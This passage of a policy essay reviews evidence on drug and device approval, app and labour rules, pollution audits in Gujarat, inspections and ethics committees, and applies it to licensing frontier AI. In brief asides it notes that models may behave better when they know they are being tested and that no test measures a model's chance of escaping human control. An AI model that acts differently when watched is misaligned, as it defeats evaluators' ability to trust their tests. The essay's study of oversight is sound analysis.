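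Critics could also dispute Peltzman's decision to value drugs mainly by the demand for them. Supporters of the law had argued that doctors believed exaggerated advertising, partly because they did not pay for what they prescribed. If so, sales are a poor guide to whether a drug works. Peltzman checked his results against expert evaluations and reached the same conclusion, but the magazine *Reason* predicted at the time that the FDA's defenders would reject the premise that consumers can judge effectiveness. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the study in the same journal. A 1977 essay in the magazine *Regulation* described policymakers' reception of such work as "exceedingly chilly".

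The 1973 article leaves out the law's effect on safety. Peltzman included it in a longer study, which estimated that sickness and death from withheld drugs cost a net $300 million to $400 million a year, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). He had allowed for the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide, a drug that caused deformities in European babies. But the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, so that success is an argument for drug approval but not for the stricter version that Congress adopted in 1962.

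More recent evidence also favours faster approval over no approval. *Peltzman Revisited* examines a 2017 change that made it easier to sell generic drugs. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell, and consumers gained more from this than they lost from reduced innovation. The paper also finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. Those vaccines still went through large trials before the public received them.

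### One threshold for every disease

A drug trial can lead a regulator to approve a useless drug or reject a useful one. By convention, trials limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5 per cent, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the least harmful limit for each of 25 leading causes of death.

They had to put a number on the harm of each mistake. For rejecting a useful drug, they used the severity of the disease on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how many of the people who have it die or live with disability. For approving a useless drug, they used the harm that medical treatment does, which came to 0.07 on the same scale. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so rejecting a drug that works is about ten times as bad as approving one that doesn't. Prostate cancer scores 0.05, so rejecting a useful drug is slightly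 less bad than approving a useless one.

| Disease | Severity | Best limit on approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 6.4% | 1,724 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
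| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. In the 2015 figures, the usual 2.5 per cent threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, which include breast cancer. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a free-market commentary, cited the work as proof that the FDA is "far too conservative". That is right for most of the diseases, but the commentary leaves out those for which the calculation supports more caution.

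It also leaves out the size of the trials. A conventional trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a useful drug needs 1,345 patients in each group. For 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial is larger than that. The calculation therefore usually leads to a lower bar for approval and more evidence, because missing a useful drug does so much harm.

Montazerhodjat and Lo's results depend on the rough assumptions that every drug has the same side effects and that half of the drugs entering a trial work. Real reviewers also look at more than one threshold. The method is still useful for AI, because it sets the standard of proof by how much harm each mistake would do. A model that might help someone start an epidemic would need to pass a much stricter test than one whose worst likely failure is bad legal advice.

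Agencies can be slow to adopt such ideas. The FDA has drafted guidance on using Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence, for the main analysis of drug trials. But the first approach the draft offers is still to calibrate a trial's design to the chance of approving a useless drug, as the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) noted with disappointment.

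### The first of its kind waits longest

Frontier models are often the first products with a particular ability, so it matters how regulators treat new kinds of product. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, studied high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers. The first device of a given type spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in FDA review than the next one. She estimated that the delay added at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a new device to market.

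An earlier version of the study, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), found that reviewers' unfamiliarity with new technology explained little of this delay. It covered 847 devices from 1977 to 2007 and examined 183 heart devices more closely. The FDA sometimes put a redesigned device in a new administrative category even though it already understood the technology, as it did with some later implantable defibrillators. The first device in such a category still took five to seven months longer, and whether the technology itself was new made almost no further difference.

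Unclear requirements seem to have caused more of the delay. After the FDA published what evidence it wanted for a type of device, approval times fell by about 40 per cent. The FDA received its first application for a drug-coated stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, in 2002, but published its criteria only in 2008, after it had approved four such stents. This suggests that an AI licensing office could save months by publishing its standard early, even if its staff learned nothing more about the technology.

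The evidence on published criteria is limited, however. It comes from 64 heart devices, only 15 of which came after the guidance, and the FDA may have written guidance once it had learned enough to work faster anyway. Stern also measured only speed, and a longer review of an unfamiliar device may have caught defects that a shorter one would have missed.

Small companies appear to avoid the wait by letting others go first. The share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 per cent lower among makers of the first heart device of a type than among makers of later ones. This supports the claim that approval is harder on newcomers, but the first product doesn't always wait longer. In medicines, where the FDA's requirements are more settled, earlier research cited by Stern found that the second drug for a disease waited about a week longer for approval than the first.

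Stern's thesis also offers evidence on capture, from the votes of more than 1,500 people on the FDA's expert advisory committees at 110 meetings over seven years. Members with financial conflicts of interest were 18 per cent more likely to vote for a new device, but no more likely to vote for a new drug. Votes for competitors' products accounted for the difference, which is the opposite of what we would expect if established firms were blocking their rivals. Stern's explanation is that one approval makes the next easier, so a company can gain when a rival's device is approved. If AI companies' advisers sat on a licensing committee, they might likewise approve a competitor's risky model because it set a convenient precedent. The votes can't prove the motive, but they are a reason to exclude members with financial ties to any developer, even if they have no stake in the model under review.

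### Rules that require no permission

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to protect personal data and fines them if they don't, but lets them release products without prior approval. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 per cent. The study estimated that consumers would lose, in the long run, 32 per cent of the value they got from apps beyond what they paid.

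Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that much of the disappearance had another cause. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was removing outdated and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time. More than 116,000 apps vanished in a single day almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, and it had shrunk by a similar amount before then. Europe also produced less than 18 per cent of revenue in Google's store, so a European law would have to be very burdensome to drive out a third of the world's apps.

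This criticism greatly weakens the claim about apps that disappeared, but the law probably had some effect. In a survey by Janßen and colleagues of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Those figures may be too low, because developers who had gone out of business couldn't answer. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations also fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, so the missing apps weren't all worthless. Google's changes to its review and search systems might explain part of that fall too, but only Google has the data to show whether they do.

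Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the law, partly because of an existing trend, but their estimate of the loss to consumers does not include the value of this gain in privacy.

A rule can also discourage innovation at companies it doesn't yet cover. French firms face much heavier labour regulation once they have 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found that firms just below that size were less likely to innovate and responded less when demand for their products grew. Their data covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007 and measured innovation by patents, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2021). Using a model fitted to these data, they estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4 per cent and welfare by the equivalent of 2.2 per cent of consumption.

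The loss was confined to small improvements. According to a Cato Institute research brief, a firm willing to cross the 50-employee threshold will aim for a breakthrough, to avoid ending up only slightly above it. The national estimate depends on the model, and labour rules are a different kind of burden from safety tests. But laws such as California's SB 53 also have a threshold, at $500 million in annual revenue. A company earning $490 million might delay a modest new product to stay below it, while one that expects to earn billions from a frontier model has little reason to delay.

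The GDPR applied even to individual developers with a single small app, whereas SB 53 places its heaviest duties on a few very large companies. The GDPR's effect on app makers is therefore a better guide to what would happen if AI rules spread to ordinary software than to how those rules affect frontier developers now.

### Why prevented disasters go uncounted

Researchers can count the drugs that companies introduce and the months that devices spend in review, but they can't count any disasters that approval prevented. Suppose an industry would have one disaster every 20 years on average without approval, and approval halves that rate. The chance of no disaster in 20 years is then about 37 per cent without approval and 61 per cent with it. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that approval worked, while a loss of 25 new drugs a year would be obvious much sooner.

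These studies measure costs more fully than benefits, which tilts the research towards finding that regulation does harm. Janßen and colleagues counted lost apps but could not put a monetary value on privacy, and Stern measured delay but not safety. Each study is useful, but together they list many costs and almost no benefits. It would be a mistake to assume that the missing benefits are zero or that they must be large enough to justify the costs.

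The public overlooks the opposite kind of harm, because it rarely hears about patients who suffer when a drug is approved slowly. Economists can partly correct for this by comparing many drugs across countries or periods, but they cannot do the same for a catastrophe that would happen only once.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared the European and American markets for coronary stents from 2004 to 2013. Private certifiers in Europe checked only that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required evidence that it worked, often from large trials. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it ten months earlier. But 20 per cent of the stents sold only in Europe had a published clinical trial, compared with 85 per cent of those the FDA had approved.

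To find out whether the extra testing was useful, Grennan and Town looked at how European hospitals used stents that were going through American trials at the same time. Use of those stents increased and became steadier, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the results. Use of stents outside American trials did neither. From these patterns and from prices, they estimated what better information was worth to patients and compared it with the delay, expense and smaller choice of products that testing brought. They found that American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best possible policy. They estimated that Europe could have gained 5 to 8 per cent in total benefit by requiring trials at least six months longer.

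So approval can be worth a delay of many months, at least for coronary stents. The study covers only that product, and it infers a stent's quality largely from doctors' choices. It also measures the value of knowing which stents work better, a benefit that arises much more often than the prevention of a rare catastrophe.

Its evidence on learning bears on Dean Ball's argument that people make AI safe by using it. European doctors used the untested stents for years and learned practically nothing, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards. Grennan and Town estimate that the gain could have reached 19 per cent if monitoring after sale had been as informative as a trial, at no extra cost. People may likewise learn little from wide use of an AI model unless developers record and share incidents.

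Europe has since tightened its device rules, and manufacturers complain that the delays reduce innovation. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the field, notes that until recently this claim rested largely on companies' own reports. It welcomes two contributions from 2026, but one is a mathematical model whose estimates depend on its assumptions and the other is a survey of manufacturers, so there is still little direct measurement.

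### Would an FDA for AI work?

All the medical studies compare one form of approval with another. Peltzman compared a strict law with a milder one, and Grennan and Town compared two systems that both checked safety. These studies can help people design an approval system, but they can't show whether AI should have one.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes approval workable for medicines. It defines approval regulation more narrowly than a licence requirement, as a system in which the regulator makes a company run tests and then uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. Most of the cost comes from the tests rather than the decision. The veto gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly than they otherwise would. Because drug companies earn most from their newest products, they also want to keep the regulator's trust for the next application. That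 incentive should be strong for AI developers, whose models earn much of their return within months.

Other conditions are harder to meet.

| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product | One molecule, which thousands of patients take | A model that developers and users can modify |
| Identifiable companies | A sponsor submits each application | A few known developers, though cheaper training could add more |
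| Tests that measure the danger | Established measures of harms such as liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Registered trials with outside doctors and statisticians | Incomplete and inconsistent records |
| Visible development | Insurers and doctors help keep out unapproved drugs | Large training runs need computing that others may detect |

A drug stays the same after approval, and its maker seeks permission for particular uses. A general-purpose model can be put to many uses, and someone can train it further or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Either change can alter its dangers, so a regulator must decide which changes create a new product. Evidence is also harder to combine, because reports about one version may not apply to another. Keeping a model unreleased is less safe than shelving a failed drug because the model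 could be stolen, so Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval before training.

Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of good tests is perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong and can estimate how often it does from large samples. AI testers may not have imagined the worst outcome, let alone estimated its probability. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike drugs, models may also behave better because they are being tested, a problem that has grown since Carpenter and Ezell wrote.

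Testers can measure fairly directly whether a model finds security flaws in software, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but they have no comparable measure of how likely a model is to escape human control. An approval rule limited to abilities that testers can measure would avoid part of Carpenter and Ezell's objection, but it would leave out some of the dangers that most worry supporters of licensing.

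The other main obstacle Carpenter and Ezell raise is enforcement. Even the FDA struggles to get the tests it asks for. Companies made 85 commitments to further study drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26. Banks are supervised much more closely, with more than 60,000 government examiners in the United States. Frontier AI had nothing similar when Carpenter and Ezell wrote. A licensing office would depend on companies for much of its evidence and might never learn about a model trained secretly or abroad.

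Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval would become more plausible if researchers agreed on standard tests and indicators of severe risk, if regulators could verify that companies had run the tests properly, and if large training runs remained few and detectable. Other countries would also need compatible minimum rules. A concentrated industry makes all this easier, since officials can watch five companies more closely than five hundred. This creates a trade-off between effective licensing and having many competitors.

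They suggest that lighter rules could help create these conditions. American drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Regulators began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, after advances in pharmacology and statistics had made better trials possible. Europe had weaker drug rules for a long time, but it moved towards the American standard, and the United States did not weaken its rules to match Europe's. Registration, incident reports and audits could give AI regulators similar experience before they have a veto.

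This process took most of a century for medicines, and crises prompted several of the changes. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning may not suit the most severe AI risks, because a society might learn what to test for only through a disaster from which it could not recover.

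## Randomised studies: whether inspections and audits work

The studies of drugs, devices and apps compared places or periods that may have differed in more than their laws. Researchers can avoid much of that problem by choosing by lottery which firms come under a rule. With enough firms, the two groups start out alike on average, so the rule probably caused any large difference that appears later. Economists have studied pollution audits and workplace inspections this way. Their results bear on whether oversight is futile, captured or ruinous to firms, but they can't show how long a licensing office would take, because no firm in these studies had to wait for approval.

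### Auditors who depended on the plants they audited

Gujarat, in western India, has fast-growing industries and some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

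The court had foreseen a conflict of interest. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could keep the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for filing false reports. These safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and gave them only a cursory review. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up. The audits had become a formality, which is what Guha and colleagues feared would happen to AI audits.

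### Changing who picks and pays

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half of the plants came under new rules:

- A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to accept the result.
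- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's figures matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

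Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of the plants still under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' readings with the colleges' own in both groups. The clearest sign of cheating was the number of readings just below the legal limit, where a false figure attracts little attention. The table shows the share of readings for airborne particles that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

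| Rules | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as above the limit for particles, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent, though the remaining gap between 39 and 14 per cent suggests that some continued.

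Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. Because the comparison is within the same firms, more honest auditors joining the scheme can't explain the difference. This is the study's best evidence that an auditor's report depends on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor.

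Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Duflo and colleagues measured emissions about six months after the last audits, leaving out plants that were also receiving extra inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of that difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

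The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened severe penalties mainly for extreme pollution. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases where it found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore mattered most to plants that expected a severe penalty. An honest audit of an AI company might likewise change little if nobody would act on a bad result.

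The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, counting the extra monitoring and some of the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and produced estimated benefits of $7,300. Duflo and colleagues call these figures "far from definitive", partly because they had to borrow estimates of pollution damage.

### Which change mattered

Plants chosen by the lottery received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Paying for accuracy seems to have helped. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, though the timing of the bonus wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the figures, and an auditor who wasn't randomly assigned would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

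The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with auditors if it had gone on longer. Gujarat's regulator nevertheless adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped pay for the study. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* notes that India's national rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment. But plants can still hire their own auditors to check their compliance, and experts quoted in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) expect the scheme's integrity to depend on the auditors' independence.

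The external auditors that AI companies agreed to hire in 2026 will have the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had if the companies choose and pay them. Assigning auditors by a yearly lottery might work badly for AI, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues see the same difficulty in financial auditing and suggest assigning auditors there for longer than a year. A government could do that for AI and pay the auditors from a levy on developers.

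### Why doubling inspections did so little

The same team ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, using the regulator's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly when the team doubled the rate of inspection at randomly chosen plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

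*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains the result. Plants that would have been just above the limit moved to just below it, but total pollution fell only modestly. The plants had equipment that reduced pollution sharply when they used it. The extra visits found many more plants somewhat above the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit, because the regulator already knew about those plants and visited them often. The regulator punished only the worst polluters, so an average plant faced little risk of punishment even if it was inspected daily.

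The team then used the experiment to fit a mathematical model of how inspectors and plants behave. In the model, inspections the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator had to judge a year's pollution from a few visits of about half an hour each, but it still knew roughly which plants to inspect. This weakens the claim that officials are too ignorant to be useful. Officials who can't measure a danger precisely may still know which AI company or model deserves attention.

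The finding also complicates the complaint that officials decide arbitrarily. Inspecting every plant at the same rate leaves little room for favouritism, but in Gujarat it would have wasted many visits. Officials who can choose where to inspect can find more violations, but they can also spare a friend or harass a critic. One compromise is to choose the auditor by lottery and let officials decide what the auditor examines. The lottery worked well for audits because it broke the tie between auditor and client, whereas random inspections sent officials to plants where there was little to find.

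Frontier AI has so few developers that an agency could inspect all of them. It would use its discretion to decide which models, dangers and internal uses to examine most closely.

The researchers also suggest that the regulator rarely punished plants because its penalties were so harsh. They compare the policy to impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred, and recommend milder, more certain penalties. An AI regulator whose only penalty was to block a model might hesitate to impose it, as the Swiss supervisors did with Credit Suisse. Fines for smaller breaches, such as late incident reports, would be easier to issue regularly.

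### Workplace inspections in California

Gujarat's regulator had limited means, so its results may not hold in a richer country. California offers a test of another charge against regulators, that inspections ruin firms. Most safety inspections target workplaces with violations or complaints, so inspected firms would look worse than others even if the inspections helped them. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* explains that California's safety agency had also chosen some workplaces at random since the 1990s.

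*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of those workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers found no harm to firms' survival, sales or credit ratings, and no effect on employment or wages.

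A study of this size could miss a small loss of jobs, and a few firms could have suffered badly without much effect on the averages. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that inspections generally destroy businesses. They provide less evidence about the cost of safety rules, because the same rules applied to both groups.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later study by the same researchers. It covered a federal programme that aimed inspections at the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, typically those with two to four times the average injury rate. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, an early account of the results, reports that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent over the following five years. The researchers also estimated that the agency could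 have prevented 66 per cent more injuries at no extra cost by sending inspectors wherever a statistical model predicted the greatest benefit. Officials' judgement in Gujarat was better than chance, but the American estimate suggests that good data can improve on an agency's usual way of choosing where to inspect.

### Inspecting the auditors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States still hire and pay their own financial auditors, but since 2002 those auditors have answered to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that Congress created to inspect and discipline them. The board must also inspect foreign auditors of companies registered with American securities regulators, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. This created a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers sort people or firms into groups.

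*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it couldn't. Auditors subject to inspection more often warned that a client might not stay in business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating reported profits. The paper found no observable difference between the groups before inspections began, and the pattern held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

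Governments that refused inspectors may have differed from the others in ways that later affected auditing, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery. Lamoreaux also counts extra warnings as a sign of better auditing, though an auditor who fears an inspector might warn about healthy companies too.

In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff studied audit clients outside the United States that were not subject to American securities rules but shared an auditor with companies that were. After the board inspected their auditors, these clients raised additional outside capital worth 0.5 per cent of their assets and increased investment by 0.3 per cent of assets, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Investors may have trusted their accounts more. That fits the hope of Rosenbacke and colleagues that outside checks can help careful AI developers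 win business.

The PCAOB inspects auditors but lets clients keep hiring and paying them, so its record suggests that inspections can help even without a central fund. Gujarat's old scheme had rules against false reports, but little effort went into checking whether auditors obeyed them. An AI law could start with an office that repeats a sample of auditors' work, and later change who pays the auditors if that proved too weak.

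### How far the results apply to frontier AI

The Gujarat colleges could use the same instruments as the auditors and compare the result with a legal limit. An inspector of AI companies could repeat some checks in a similar way, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported or protected a model's weights as it promised in its safety framework. Those checks would expose a dishonest auditor but not a bad test, because two honest evaluators who run the same weak test for dangerous behaviour will get the same reassuring result. The evidence from Gujarat therefore supports audits of what companies do more strongly than it supports certificates that a model is safe.

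Pollution and injuries are also common, and the effect of inspections on rare disasters is much harder to detect, even in a randomised study. Suppose each of the 818 workplaces in the California study had faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and inspections halved it. After ten years, we would expect about four catastrophes in the uninspected group and two in the inspected one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. We would learn even less from randomising inspections among frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them.

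Researchers could still experiment on the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a government could plant a known flaw in several copies of a model and give them to evaluators, some paid by the developer and others from a public fund. The share of evaluators who reported the flaw would give a rough estimate of the catch rate in the break-even rule, and comparing the two groups would show whether that rate depends on who pays. The estimate would probably be too high for the most serious dangers, because whoever plants a flaw must already have thought of it.

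## Case histories: what oversight committees have done

The randomised studies measured how much oversight changed the average firm. Case histories can follow one group as it decides to hold back someone else's work, and show who knew about a problem and who could have acted on it. They can't show how often committees succeed, because writers pick memorable cases. Suppose 90 out of 100 committees do their job quietly and 10 fail in public. If authors write about all the failures but only five of the successes, two thirds of the committees readers hear about will have failed.

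People who argue about AI oversight pick the cases that suit them, such as a university ethics board that spent months on a harmless questionnaire or the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

### The committee that relaxed its own rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria might cause disease, and in 1974 a small group of American scientists called for a worldwide moratorium on such experiments until someone had assessed the risks. In February 1975, 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with rules. Each type of experiment would need containment to match what the Congressional Research Service (1982) called its "perceived hypothetical risk". Physical containment ranged from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed room, and biological containment meant using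 bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), whose first members were mostly scientists, met immediately after the conference to turn these principles into detailed guidelines. It made recommendations to the director of the National Institutes of Health, according to NIH's description of the committee, and could not ban anything itself. But most of the funding for this research was federal, so a university scientist who ignored the guidelines could lose grants. The director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the first guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after the committee's first meeting. He did so without waiting for the environmental impact statement because he thought it most urgent to let research proceed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

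The early rules proved stricter than necessary. Fredrickson wrote in the preface to his memoir that the Asilomar scheme had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Dean Ball raised the same problem about AI. NIH scientists partly overcame this problem by testing the danger directly. They gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour-causing virus in a high-containment laboratory, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. Looser rules took effect in January 1979. By about 1982 the committee had finished most of its original task and left the few remaining checks to local institutions.

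LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, estimates that Asilomar and the committee set research back by two or three years at most. He is sympathetic to the committee, and his estimate can't be tested. Even the committee's supporters found it slow. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped lead the call for caution, complained that it was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Walters largely blames the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear procedure for revision, so any proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. The first revision took thirty months, and the leading AI model would now change many times in that period.

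Several things help explain why this committee relaxed the strict rules, when an official who feared blame would have kept them. Its members knew the science, and their colleagues felt every month of delay. They met in public and published their records. In late 1978 NIH also widened the membership beyond scientists, which made it harder to portray a relaxation as scientists doing themselves a favour. The change also took a great deal of effort from NIH's leadership. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his time on the subject from 1976 to 1978.

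The committee was also lucky that the danger it dealt with was small and fairly easy to test. Its history shows that a committee can loosen rules as evidence comes in, but not whether its members would have tightened them, against the wishes of their own profession, if the mice had fallen ill.

NIH did punish one serious breach. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation. He had misled regulators, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014). Fredrickson appointed a separate group to investigate and imposed the penalties it recommended, which affected Cline's existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years. NIH could not penalise private companies in this way, though Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent the committee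 their plans for large-scale production.

Abolishing the NIH committee proved harder than relaxing its rules. In 1980 and 1981, some of the scientists who had organised Asilomar proposed abolishing it. It survived, and from the mid-1980s it reviewed experiments that put new genes into patients. Morgan, in *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role*, reported that the technology had outpaced the committee's charter while other agencies were moving into its field. The FDA built up its own expertise, so researchers faced two reviews, a public one by the committee and a private one by the FDA. In 1996 the NIH director tried to abolish the committee but, after protests, settled for ending its role in approving individual trials. NIH stopped the committee's reviews of trials in 2019 and made it a general adviser on new biotechnology, 37 years after it had largely finished the job it was created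 for. A legislature could keep an AI committee from outlasting its purpose by giving it an end date and voting on whether to extend it.

### Ethics boards and the studies they held up

Gene therapy trials also need approval from an institutional review board, the ethics committee that American universities and hospitals must consult before most research on people. Congress made these boards compulsory for federally funded research in 1974 because of the scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932, the US Public Health Service had followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis, and it withheld penicillin after the drug became the standard treatment. A panel of medical experts reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. It ended in 1972, after a former Health Service employee took the story to the press.

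The 1969 panel shows that review by experts is not enough if all of them share the researchers' assumptions. A modern board must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. It can demand changes to a study or reject it, and the institution's managers can't overrule a rejection.

The boards have since provided some of the best evidence for the bureaucracy objection. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for one low-risk observational study at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The paperwork took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Ten boards gave the study a quick review, 31 insisted on a full one, one exempted it although it didn't qualify, and one rejected it as too dangerous. Every board had the same proposal, so the differences must have come from the boards themselves.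 Twelve boards asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants.

Oversight can also delay work that makes people safer. In Michigan, a project led by Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University used a short checklist to prevent infections from catheters, and infection rates in intensive care fell by as much as two thirds. His university's board had exempted the project from full review. In late 2007 the federal office that supervises the boards decided this was a mistake, and the work stopped for weeks or months until the office let it resume in early 2008.

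These cases show the burden boards impose when they review low-risk work. The benefits are much harder to measure, because nobody can count the abusive studies that boards deterred scientists from proposing. Boards made another Tuskegee less likely, but so did lawsuits and changes in medical ethics.

Much of the waste came from having dozens of boards review the same study. Since 2018, NIH has required a single board for most of the multi-site studies it funds. For frontier AI, this supports President Trump's complaint about fifty separate approval processes more than it supports having no approval process at all. The rules also grew in scope. Congress wrote them after a deadly experiment, but they came to govern questionnaires, and a law on frontier models could spread to ordinary software in much the same way.

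### Boeing and the overseer who came too close

Ethics boards often demand too much of researchers they hardly know. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which some proposals for AI law copy, demanded too little of Boeing, a company it knew well.

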